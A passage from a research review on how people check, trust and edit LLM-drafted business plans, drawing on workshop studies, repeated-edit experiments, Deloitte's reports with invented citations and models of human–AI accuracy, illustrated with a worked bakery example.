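Romero Lauro and colleagues advertised their BizChat workshops in Pittsburgh as help with business planning because small business owners at earlier workshops had said that they could not leave their businesses for general AI training. They used errors that participants noticed in their own drafts to start the group's discussion of why and how to check AI output, rather than opening the sessions with an explanation of hallucinations or biased training data.

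With this approach, the owner sees at once that fluent text can be false, because she already knows the right answer. She also spends the time on a plan she needs. But one of the researchers' community partners raised concerns about transparency because the publicity did not put AI first. Participants also disagreed about whether trusted community members or outside experts should introduce such tools.

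The workshops show that owners can find some errors and that these errors lead to useful conversations. But the researchers had no comparison group and did not count the errors that participants missed, so the workshops do not show whether participants found more errors in their next draft after these conversations, or whether a lecture would have worked as well.

The method also gives owners feedback only on the mistakes they notice. If the bakery owner corrects the price of a loaf but overlooks the permit, nobody tells her about the permit, and she may leave more confident in the rest of the plan. A group whose drafts contain no obvious errors would have little to discuss. An organiser could address both problems by adding a prepared draft with planted errors and revealing them all at the end.

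### What to teach, and how to test it

No published experiment covered here shows that training reduces overreliance when people write or judge business plans. Practice has the best indirect support, from the sunscreen experiment and the French workshop, but in neither did people search a long document for errors and then learn what they had missed. Experiments by Cabrera and others suggest that telling people specifically where a tool fails may also help. But Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the type of content, so it is unclear whether a founder who learns to distrust what a tool says about rents and permits would check those claims more carefully than the rest of a plan.

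General lectures and warnings are the hardest kind of training to justify, because they can make people trust AI less without helping them find errors. A company with two hours for training has more reason to have staff review old AI drafts from its own work, and then show them the errors, than to give a talk on how LLMs work.

A trial to test this could randomly assign 400 first-time founders to one of four two-hour sessions: prompting, how and where LLMs fail, practice with feedback, or business planning without any mention of AI. The session without AI is needed because two hours of thinking about plans might make anyone more careful.

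A week later, all of them would review the same LLM draft for an invented shop. It would contain some sound but surprising suggestions and ten planted errors, including a wrong fee, a break-even date that doesn't follow from the costs, and a missing permit. The researchers would count the errors that remained and the correct claims that people deleted, to tell better judgement from general suspicion. Participants would then write a plan with an LLM themselves, since lessons in prompting can only improve a draft that people prompt for. Another 100 founders would plan the shop without AI, to show how many think of the permit unaided.

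The size of the groups depends on how much people differ. If the number of errors they miss has a standard deviation of 2.5, an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of one error requires this many people per session:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.5² / 1² = 98

Three months later, the researchers would repeat the review with a draft that came from a newer model and contained different errors. If the founders who had practised still found more errors than the other founders, without deleting more correct claims, they would have learned to judge a plan rather than to recognise one LLM's mistakes.

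## Repeated use and successive drafts

A bakery owner who never takes a course still learns about her LLM by using it. Over several months she may come to trust it more or less than she did at first. Her plan changes too, and each round of editing can remove errors, add new ones or build on old ones. These processes are separate, so she can learn exactly how far to trust the model and still send the bank a plan with a mistake from the first draft.

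### How feedback corrects trust

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) describes trust as a loop. A person has a goal, decides whether to trust the model, acts on its output and evaluates the result. That evaluation affects the person's next decision about whether to trust the model.

Feedback on a draft's errors helps a business owner learn when to check rents more carefully. The owner calls the letting agent, learns that the draft's figure is $1,000 too low, and checks the next rent more carefully. Feedback is much less useful for a third-year sales forecast, because actual sales are known only years later, and whether they match the forecast depends on much besides its quality.

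The owner also learns very little from one result. Suppose a good forecasting tool comes within 10% of actual sales in 60% of years, and a poor one does so in 40%. She starts out thinking her tool is equally likely to be good or poor. If the first forecast comes within 10%, she should be 60% sure the tool is good. She would need eight such successes in a row to be 95% sure, which would take eight years.

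Errors that she overlooks distort the feedback further. Suppose a draft has 50 claims, five of them wrong, and she checks ten at random. The chance that all ten are right is:

(45/50) × (44/49) × … × (36/41) = 0.31

Nearly one time in three, she would find no errors and might conclude that the draft is sound. Her trust can therefore grow with use even if neither the model nor her checking has improved.

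### What people do after meeting an invented fact

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people online in December 2024 and January 2025, using open questions about their experience with ChatGPT. Nearly all were in Germany, Switzerland or Austria. About two-thirds of the LLM users had noticed a hallucination. Trust had not changed for 49%, had fallen slightly for 20% and had fallen a lot for 31%.

Most participants kept using LLMs but checked the output according to what was at stake. About half (51%) said they checked selectively, 38% always and 11% never. One participant trusted the model completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct.

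Checking claims more carefully when the stakes are higher is sensible if people can tell which claims matter. The bakery owner would probably check the size of the loan. She might not check a customer count in the marketing section, even though the loan depends on it.

The survey recorded what people said at a single moment, so it can't show how their trust developed. Some participants lost trust only when the researchers showed them an example of a hallucination, so the 31% is partly a result of the survey itself. Others said they always checked, but also admitted relying on ChatGPT's summaries without question.

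Records of real conversations avoid some of these problems. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied what people typed after an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity. When the answer contained something to check, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed it. Users may also have checked answers elsewhere, which the records would not show.

Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, mostly because some conversations contained much more questioning than others. Within the same conversation, estimates of the difference ranged from slightly negative to about eight points. An owner who catches a wrong rent figure may therefore accept the next figure almost as readily as before. An LLM classified the replies, and one person checked a sample of its decisions.

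*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that checking is a routine largely separate from trust. If so, a company can require staff to confirm every rent figure by calling the letting agent, without having to make them suspicious of AI, just as a bank asks for accounts from customers it trusts.

Few researchers have followed the same setting over time. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports three surveys at an academic institute over about six months. By the last survey, all respondents used ChatGPT, 95.7% of them daily. They turned to AI more often for difficult tasks (74%) than for simple ones (57%). The researchers suggest that the main constraint had moved from producing work to checking it. The published percentages are all consistent with a final group of 23 people, and they measure how much people used AI, not how many errors they accepted.

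### A theory about managers' judgement

Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues argue that habitual use of AI can weaken the judgement managers need to check its output. Their 2026 paper in the *Academy of Management Review* is theoretical and does not measure effects on managers. It concerns practical wisdom, which managers develop through experience, reflection and contact with other people.

Managers who rely on LLMs may gradually lose knowledge that would help them question a forecast. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) calls this "epistemic de-skilling" and predicts it mainly under intense time pressure. For example, a manager in a hurry might ask an LLM to forecast a bakery's sales instead of visiting three nearby shops, as she normally would. She saves an afternoon but doesn't learn that the office workers leave the street by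 four o'clock, so she is less equipped to question the next forecast she reads.

They expect the opposite, "epistemic up-skilling", when managers know they will have to defend their decisions. LLMs often explain their answers poorly, so a manager who has to justify a decision must work out the missing reasons herself. This takes persistent effort but may improve her judgement.

A weakness in this part of the theory is that LLMs readily produce fluent reasons, and a busy manager may not notice that anything is missing. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked data specialists to justify their choices, 77% repeated the AI agent's arguments. This suggests that a lender should ask questions the model can't answer for the founder, such as which customers she has spoken to. The experiment does not refute the theory, because it did not compare people who expected to defend their decisions with people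 who didn't.

*The human side of generative artificial intelligence in business* (2026) draws on interviews, focus groups and digital diaries with strategy consultants, who said they chose deliberately which parts of their work on business models to give to AI, and described tensions over trust and skills. These accounts can't establish whether the consultants' judgement got better or worse. To find out, researchers would have to assign managers to work with or without AI for perhaps a year, and have them assess new proposals unaided at the beginning and the end.

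### When people edit an AI's plan

People who edit a model's plan can correct its mistakes, but they can also make a correct plan worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online and an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out step by step in a simulation.

Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Some could supervise the execution by approving each action, giving feedback or choosing a different action. Others could do both, and the rest could do neither. Nobody could return to the plan once execution had begun.

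| Correct results | Initial plan | No involvement | Edited plan | Supervised execution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | Good | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

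Editing improved only the currency plan. One of its steps contained two transactions, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but few succeeded. Editing lowered the average quality of all three good plans, and the alarm task had significantly fewer correct results.

Supervising execution helped with the Japan trip task. The plan was good, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and participants who were supervising could correct it. No form of involvement made a significant difference to the results averaged over all six tasks.

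Participants were poor at telling which plans to trust. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan and 81% to 97% trusted each good one. According to He and colleagues, the plans' clear structure may have made them look right. One participant left most plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

These figures slightly exaggerate how badly the plans misled people, because the flawed credit-card plan still led to the right result 78% of the time without any user involvement. The currency plan is a clearer case because it never worked unless someone edited it, yet 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

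GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and a current one would probably write fewer flawed plans for such tasks. Users would then have fewer flaws to fix and more good plans that their edits could make worse. But each task had a known correct result, unlike most decisions in a business plan, and participants had no special knowledge of the subject. The bakery owner knows her street and her customers, so her edits have a better chance of improving the draft. She can also revise the plan until she signs the lease.

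### Errors that repeated editing adds

An LLM can introduce mistakes into correct text. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with real documents from 52 fields, including accounting. They asked a model to make a change and then reverse it. For example, the model split an organisation's accounts into files by type of expense, then merged them in date order. If the model had made no mistakes, the result would have matched the original.

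The researchers repeated this with different changes until each model had made 20 edits, and no one corrected the document between edits. A program compared the content with the original, ignoring harmless differences such as 0.2 kg in place of 200 g.

| Model | Content score after 2 edits | Content score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
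| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |

These were the best of 19 models, and they lost 25% on average, compared with 50% across all the models. The scores weight different parts of a document, so a 25% loss does not mean that a quarter of the sentences were false.

The damage keeps building up after the first edits, but more slowly. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing 5.7% of the remaining content with every pair of edits, its final score would have been about 56 (100 × 0.943¹⁰) instead of 71.5.

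About 80% of the total loss came from sudden, severe failures, which the researchers defined as a drop of at least ten points in a document's score in one pair of edits. The bakery's plan could therefore survive several rounds intact and then lose important content in the next. By then, the owner may have concluded from the earlier rounds that she doesn't need to check.

The damage from the best models was also harder to spot, because they mainly altered content, while weaker models mainly deleted it. An owner would probably notice a missing hiring plan, but not an hourly wage that had changed from $15 to $18.

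Repeated editing damaged longer documents more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that LLMs process) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. A twelve-page plan might have 7,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 and three older models did worse when given basic tools for reading files and running code.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the experiment as a stress test and says commercial systems can reduce the damage with extra checks. Many of the edits also reorganised whole documents, which was harder for the models than changing a few words. An owner who asks for a new paragraph on parking should expect fewer errors than the models made in the experiment.

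Models are improving quickly. GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, compared with 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the test. All three of the best models now have successors. But longer or combined edits are still harder in newer tests. In *DocOps* (July 2026), performance fell substantially when a task required keeping track of a document over many steps. In *WordEval* (November 2026), even the strongest of eight systems that edit Word documents did worse on combinations of edits than on single ones.

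The owner can protect her plan by asking for changes to one section at a time and using her word processor to compare each version with the last. The comparison will show the altered wage, but not an error that has been there since the first draft.

### Polished documents draw fewer questions

Evidence from early 2026 suggests that people question finished-looking work less than ordinary chat answers. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week in January. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

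| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned the reasoning | −3.1 points |

Across the whole sample, people who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't. But when Claude produced an artifact, people questioned its reasoning less, even though they refined their work more. They may have used the extra rounds to adjust the work's content and appearance. A business owner could therefore revise her plan five times without asking where any of the figures came from.

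The differences are small and may not be caused by polish. Anthropic points out that accuracy matters less for some artifacts, and that people may test an app or show a draft to a colleague outside the chat. The category also mixes documents with code, so it does not show how people treat written plans in particular.

Biswas and Lin found a similar pattern when they identified the tenth of longer conversations in which users questioned the most answers. This group included 14.0% of the conversations about technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. Someone who asks a model to polish their own email may have little to dispute.

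### A tool for exploring alternatives

If people rarely question a finished document, a planning tool could keep the plan visibly unfinished for longer. *Meflex* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built for students that does this. Each idea is a card on a canvas. A user can extend a card to develop the same idea or branch from it to try an alternative. They can also open any card to write sections such as the market analysis and the funding plan. After each reply, the LLM asks a question that invites the user to reconsider. It also summarises how each new version of an idea differs from earlier ones.

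The bakery owner could plan a shop with seating in one branch and a takeaway counter in another, then compare them before choosing. BizChat gives her one complete draft, and its users in Pittsburgh averaged less than one edit each.

Thirty people at a university, 21 of them with no startup experience, tried Meflex for 40 to 60 minutes. They chose from ten set topics, such as e-bike sharing. Most average ratings were between 5.5 and 6.5 out of 7. One participant realised after reading a summary that the customers they had described did not match what the product offered, and rewrote part of the plan. Others said the questions made them reconsider their assumptions.

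Luo and colleagues conclude that Meflex promotes deeper thinking and reduces mental effort, but their study had no comparison group and relied on participants' own reports. They did not measure whether the plans contained fewer errors. Meflex's summaries compare a plan's versions and sections with one another, so they can reveal contradictions but not a wrong assumption that every version shares.

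### How one customer count spreads through a plan

Suppose the bakery owner doesn't know how many people will visit her second shop. She accepts a planning tool's suggestion of 300 customers a day, although 200 would be realistic. The first draft assumes that each customer spends $7 and that the shop opens 300 days a year:

300 × $7 × 300 = $630,000 in yearly sales

In the next round, she asks for a hiring plan. The model allows one employee for every 50 daily customers, for a total of six employees at $30,000 a year each. She then asks how much to borrow. The model suggests $240,000, based on $800 of ovens and fittings per daily customer, with repayments of $48,000 a year.

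She later adds an estimate of 200 customers a day to the marketing section, based on receipts from her first shop. When she asks the model to remove inconsistencies, it changes her 200 to 300 because the other sections all use 300. The plan is now consistent, but it has lost its only realistic estimate. In the last round, she asks for a more convincing version for the bank, and the model changes "about 300 customers" to "a conservative estimate of 300 customers, in line with planned staffing".

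The table compares the final plan with what happens if 200 customers come, and with a plan that assumed 200 from the start.

| Per year | Final plan, 300 customers | Same shop, 200 customers | Plan made for 200 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $630,000 | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Ingredients (35% of sales) | $220,500 | $147,000 | $147,000 |
| Wages | $180,000 | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| Rent | $36,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
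| Other costs | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Loan repayments | $48,000 | $48,000 | $32,000 |
| Profit or loss | $65,500 | −$71,000 | $5,000 |

A realistic first draft would have shown a shop that barely breaks even, and the owner might have decided not to open it. Instead, she hires six people, borrows $240,000 and loses $71,000 a year.

The sales forecast, staffing and loan in the final plan all come from the same guess, so the staffing and loan only appear to support the forecast. Every calculation is correct, so a judge model given only the plan may not detect a problem. If the user challenges the forecast in the chat, the model that drafted the plan can generate a justification from figures it derived from that guess.

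The error also takes more work to correct in later drafts. In the first draft, she would have had to change the customer count and the sales figure. By the last, she must also change the wages, the loan, the repayments, the profit and the sentences that describe them, and she may miss one.

She can catch the error early by marking the 300 as a guess and working out how many customers the plan needs. After ingredients, each daily customer contributes $1,365 a year ($7 × 300 × 0.65). The wages, rent, other costs and repayments come to $344,000:

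344,000 / 1,365 = 252

The shop loses money if fewer than about 252 customers come each day. Before she asks for a hiring plan, she can compare that number with the receipts from her first shop and spend a few mornings counting the people who walk past the new one.

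## Why human oversight is still needed, and what it requires

Human oversight means that a person reviews AI output and has the authority and the means to change or reject it. People defend it for three reasons. The person may know things the LLM doesn't, as when a bakery owner stands outside her new shop and counts the people who pass. Models also still fail at much professional work, and somebody has to answer to the bank if the plan is wrong. Each reason justifies a different kind of review, and better models would weaken some of them more than others.

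### Models still fail at much professional work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 met that standard on 41.3% of the projects. On the other 58.7%, its work was worse than the professional's.

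The score is rising too fast to support a permanent rule. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The index also doesn't measure errors in business plans or how many of the failures a client would have noticed.

A high failure rate justifies human review only if the reviewer can recognise the failures. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied models up to GPT-4 and found that people often overlooked wrong answers to difficult questions, and that the models still failed at some questions people find easy. Someone reviewing a business plan from such a model could not find every error by checking only the parts that looked hard.

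Even rare errors can justify a check. Suppose a future model gets only one rent in a hundred badly wrong, and such an error costs the bakery owner $12,000 a year. Checking the rent is then worth up to $120 to her, and a call to the letting agent costs far less. If a wrong claim would cost her only $50, the same model would be good enough to trust without a check.

### What the owner knows and wants

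Reviewing the draft can help an owner notice facts that the plan is missing. She can type what she knows into the model, and tools like BizChat are designed to collect such facts, but she first has to realise that a fact matters. For example, she may not think to mention that her head baker plans to leave until she reads a hiring plan that depends on him.

The experiment by Cristofaro and colleagues offers only indirect evidence that this knowledge helps.

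Her aims are a separate matter, because more evidence can't settle them. Suppose a model calculates, correctly, that the second shop has a 75% chance of earning $30,000 a year and a 25% chance of losing $71,000. On average she would gain:

0.75 × $30,000 − 0.25 × $71,000 = $4,750

An owner with savings might reasonably accept a risk that an owner whose house secures the loan might reasonably refuse. A better model could estimate the probabilities more accurately, but it could not make this choice for an owner unless she had already told it how much she was willing to lose.

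### Someone has to answer for the plan

If the shop fails, the bank will seek repayment from the owner, even if the LLM makes fewer mistakes than she does. Accountability is therefore the argument for human oversight that better models weaken least.

Accountability gives the owner a motive to check the plan, but it does not ensure that she will check it or that she will check the right things. A person can answer for a document without having read it, as many people do for a tax return that their accountant prepared. False references in two reports by the consulting firm Deloitte reached the client, even though the firm was plainly responsible for its work.

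### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the IT system behind its penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000 (US$290,000). The final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long, according to Fortune (2025).

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. The client had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. Shortly before delivery, the team also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete the report's citations to match a style guide. Both jobs looked clerical, and for the citations the team gave the AI its complete source list.

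Several people then reviewed the text.

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Deloitte's review before delivery | Some AI errors, but not all |
| An official's list, 1 July 2025 | Broken links and page-number problems |
| An academic and a journalist, 22 August | Works that did not exist, and a wrong title |
| The journalist's second enquiry, 27 August | An invented quotation from a judge, and a citation to an unrelated case |
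| Deloitte's further review, by 2 September | More errors |

In emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released, the official listed 12 items, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The official called them "initial formatting issues", so colleagues may have checked more. But checking links misses any source without one, and the invented books had no links. To confirm that a book exists, a reviewer has to search for its title.

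That search takes little time. The draft had at least 138 footnotes, and 138 searches at five minutes each would take 11.5 hours. Checking whether each source supports the sentence it follows takes longer. The journalist pointed out that Deloitte had cited a real article, under the wrong title, to support a principle of software design, although the article was about conditions on welfare.

Even checking every reference can miss errors. The department later released a table in which a checker had marked each citation as accurate or in need of review. Two of the citations marked accurate list the same article under different journals, so at least one is probably wrong.

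The academic was Chris Rudge of the University of Sydney, according to Accounting Times, and the false references named Rudge's colleagues. Rudge knew the field and noticed errors that trained consultants and the client's staff had missed.

Deloitte's accounts of its own review are hard to reconcile. In the September letter, the firm wrote that all team members had received training that covered the importance of checking AI output against sources, and that staff had reviewed the output accordingly. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements could be true if staff checked the output but did not meet the firm's rules for review.

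The department also complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors. It asked for the final instalment back, and Paoli (2025) reported that the firm had agreed to a partial refund. The refund was A$97,587, about 22% of the contract, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that in December 2025 officials were reviewing Deloitte's status as an approved supplier.

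Deloitte reissued the report and said the corrections changed none of its findings. That may be right, because the review also drew on interviews and an analysis of the code. But without reliable references, readers had to take more of the report on trust.

### Deloitte's plan for health workers in Newfoundland and Labrador

The second case is closer to a business plan. In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a plan by Deloitte to guide ten years of hiring in its health system, as CTV News reported. The 526-page plan cost nearly C$1.6 million. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations in it to papers that did not exist or appeared not to.

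Deloitte cited one paper to support the claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones, and another to support the claim that local recruitment is usually the cheapest strategy. Both claims sound plausible, and a budget could depend on either. Reporters found the problem by asking the supposed authors. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, replied that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one.

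Deloitte acknowledged that the four citations were incorrect and accepted that it was "fully responsible for the quality of our work", but stood by its recommendations, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. It later said it had used AI to support a small number of research citations, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). The contract, signed in 2023, had no terms about AI.

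Neither news organisation describes what checks Deloitte or the province made before publication, so it is unclear whether a reviewer looked at the false citations and accepted them or nobody looked at them before they were published.

The province changed its contract templates within days of the first report, and the provincial accounting body opened an investigation of Deloitte (Brake, 2026, *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*). In March 2026 the government was still considering compensation. By August a watchdog had concluded that it couldn't investigate the firm's use of AI (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). Internal emails showed that Deloitte had helped the government write its response to the newspaper's original investigation.

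These cases show that a responsible firm, a training course and a human review are not enough if nobody opens the sources. We can't use them to estimate how often consultants pass on AI errors, because they became news when outsiders checked the references, while reports with undiscovered errors, or with none, attract no attention.

### The case against a human reviewer

Reviewers can also make good output worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating content tended to show gains.

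Their analysis covers experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, so it offers little direct evidence about current LLMs. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's alone. This pattern may matter more now than it did then, because as models improve, the AI will be more accurate than the person on more decisions.

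Experiments with LLMs have had similar results. People who edited good plans, consultants who departed from GPT-4's draft of a product launch, and trained physicians who consulted an LLM all tended to do worse than the model alone. A business owner who rewrites a sound draft to feel that she has contributed may make it worse.

However, people can only use the better of the two if they know beforehand which one it is. BCG's consultants could not tell from their assignments, and researchers would have to follow many shops for years to find out for business plans.

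### A model of when AI helps or harms

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. Its mathematical model covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bakery's second shop will break even. The owner and the AI each hold some pieces of evidence. In the simplest version, every piece is equally informative, so whoever holds more is right more often.

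Their accuracy together depends on how much evidence each of them has, how much of it they share, and how the owner combines the two. The researchers define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already holds:

overlap = pieces they both hold / pieces the AI holds

An ideal reviewer accounts for the overlap between her own information and the AI's. On average, her judgment is at least as accurate as either source alone, and it is more accurate than the AI's answer unless the AI already has all of her information. This is a mathematical version of the argument that review helps because the owner knows things the AI doesn't.

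Real people may instead treat everything the AI tells them as new. They then count the shared evidence twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. In the model, such a person adds the two bodies of evidence like this:

total = own evidence + trust × AI's evidence

Trust of 1 means that she gives the AI's evidence its full weight, and 0.5 means that she halves it.

The table applies the model's formulas to an invented case. The owner has 12 pieces of evidence, which make her right 76.0% of the time on her own. Her trust is 1.

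| What the AI holds | AI alone | Owner with AI, counting twice | Ideal owner with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pieces, all new to her | 65.8% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| 4 pieces, all of which she has | 65.8% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| 24 pieces, 6 of which she has | 84.1% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

A weak AI helps a professional if it adds information she lacks, but makes her slightly less accurate if it only repeats what she already knows. The forecast of 300 customers a day misled the owner in a similar way, because the staffing plan and the loan seemed to confirm the forecast even though they were based on it.

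Someone who counts twice does worse with the AI than alone only if two conditions hold:

overlap > 1 − trust / 2

AI's evidence / own evidence < (trust + 2 × overlap − 2) / trust

If a professional fully trusts the AI, its advice can lower her accuracy only when she already has more than half of its evidence. If she already has 80% of it, the advice will lower her accuracy when the AI has less than 60% as much evidence as she does. At half trust, the advice can do harm only when she already has more than 75% of the AI's evidence, so some distrust protects a person whose AI mostly repeats her own views.

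Distrusting the AI makes an owner less accurate when it knows more than she does. If the owner in the last row of the table gave the AI a quarter of its proper weight, she would be right 81.7% of the time, which is better than working alone but worse than accepting the AI's answer.

Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 quiz answers on maths, physics and moral reasoning. People answered alone, saw the response of GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, although they gave the AI only about 29% of the weight an ideal reviewer would have given it. People using GPT-4o scored 85.1%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. The scores of people using Llama did not differ significantly from those of Llama alone.

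The researchers then simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule raised accuracy with GPT-4o to 87.7%, but with Llama, the weaker model, it was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than real people, who, unlike the rule, could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning.

The quiz does not test the model's prediction that an AI can harm people who count evidence twice. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and harm would require about 86% at the level of trust these people showed. Overlap is probably much higher in business planning, because the LLM works from what the owner has typed, but nobody has measured it there.

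Double-counting also can't explain the largest failures. In the invented case, it lowers the accuracy of an owner who fully trusts the AI by at most about 1.3 percentage points, whatever information the AI has. The losses on the Kleding case were more than ten times as large, because the researchers had chosen a question that GPT-4 got wrong. The invented case describes average accuracy over many questions, most of which the AI gets right.

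The bakery owner should bring evidence that the LLM lacks. An hour spent counting passers-by will improve the plan more than an hour spent rewording it. Zewe (2026) suggests in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* that software could step in when a user is likely to mistake the AI's agreement for confirmation. For example, a planning tool could print "based on your own estimate" beside the figure of 300 customers.

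### What the law and contracts require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or reverse the system's output.

Business planning is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an owner who drafts a plan with a chatbot has no duty under Article 14. Some related uses are on the list, including AI that screens job applicants and AI that assesses an individual's creditworthiness. The credit category might cover a sole trader who borrows in her own name, but not a company. The 2026 amendments postponed the duty for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

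For consultants, contracts are likely to matter more. Australia's Department of Finance has added clauses to its contract templates that let a government client refuse or consent to the use of AI. If the client consents, the supplier must check the output and keep detailed records of how it used AI. According to Oberon Review, the government also planned a clause that keeps contractors fully responsible whether or not they use AI. Newfoundland and Labrador requires suppliers to declare every intended use of AI and reserves the right to audit them.

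Disclosure of AI use would have given the Australian department a reason to check the citations closely. A duty to check the output would have helped less, because Deloitte's staff did check it and missed some of the errors. None of these requirements specifies what a check must involve.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to form her own view before she reads the draft. For example, a bakery owner could spend five minutes writing down the rent and number of customers she expects. Researchers have tested this technique, a form of cognitive forcing, with mixed results, but they have not tested it with business plans.

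The reviewer also needs time, though extra time helps only if she spends it on the evidence. The business experiments did not test the effect of time. Officials at the Australian department had until the end of the next day to comment on a long report, which is hardly enough time to check its sources.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues with factual questions gives better support for access to sources. Deloitte's team already had its source list, so a firm also has to make sure someone opens the sources. A judge model also needs access to them.

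Researchers have not isolated the effect of giving reviewers the authority to reject AI advice. The evaluators at MIT Solve were free to overrule GPT-4 and still followed many of its recommendations, so formal authority is not enough. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion article by a technology executive, argues that reviewers also need alternatives, evidence and a workable way to object. It warns that oversight becomes a formality if managers must defend every departure from the AI's advice. An employer could test this by planting errors in AI-drafted plans, asking half of its reviewers to justify rejections and the other half to justify acceptances, and counting the errors each group lets through.

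Finally, a reviewer needs a record of what she checked. The Australian templates require records of how a supplier used AI, which is different from a record of who opened which source. The bakery owner's might look like this:

| Claim in the draft | Her view beforehand | What she checked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent of $2,000 a month | $3,000 | Letting agent's price | Corrected |
| 300 customers a day | 200 | Receipts and a count of passers-by | Corrected |
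| No permit for the ovens | Unsure | City permit office | Added |
| Open an hour earlier | Against it | Hourly sales at the first shop | Accepted |

None of the experiments tested whether keeping such a record reduces errors, and a busy owner could fill it in without checking anything. But unlike a signature, the record contains claims that a lender can verify, for example by picking two rows and asking to see the receipts and the letting agent's reply.
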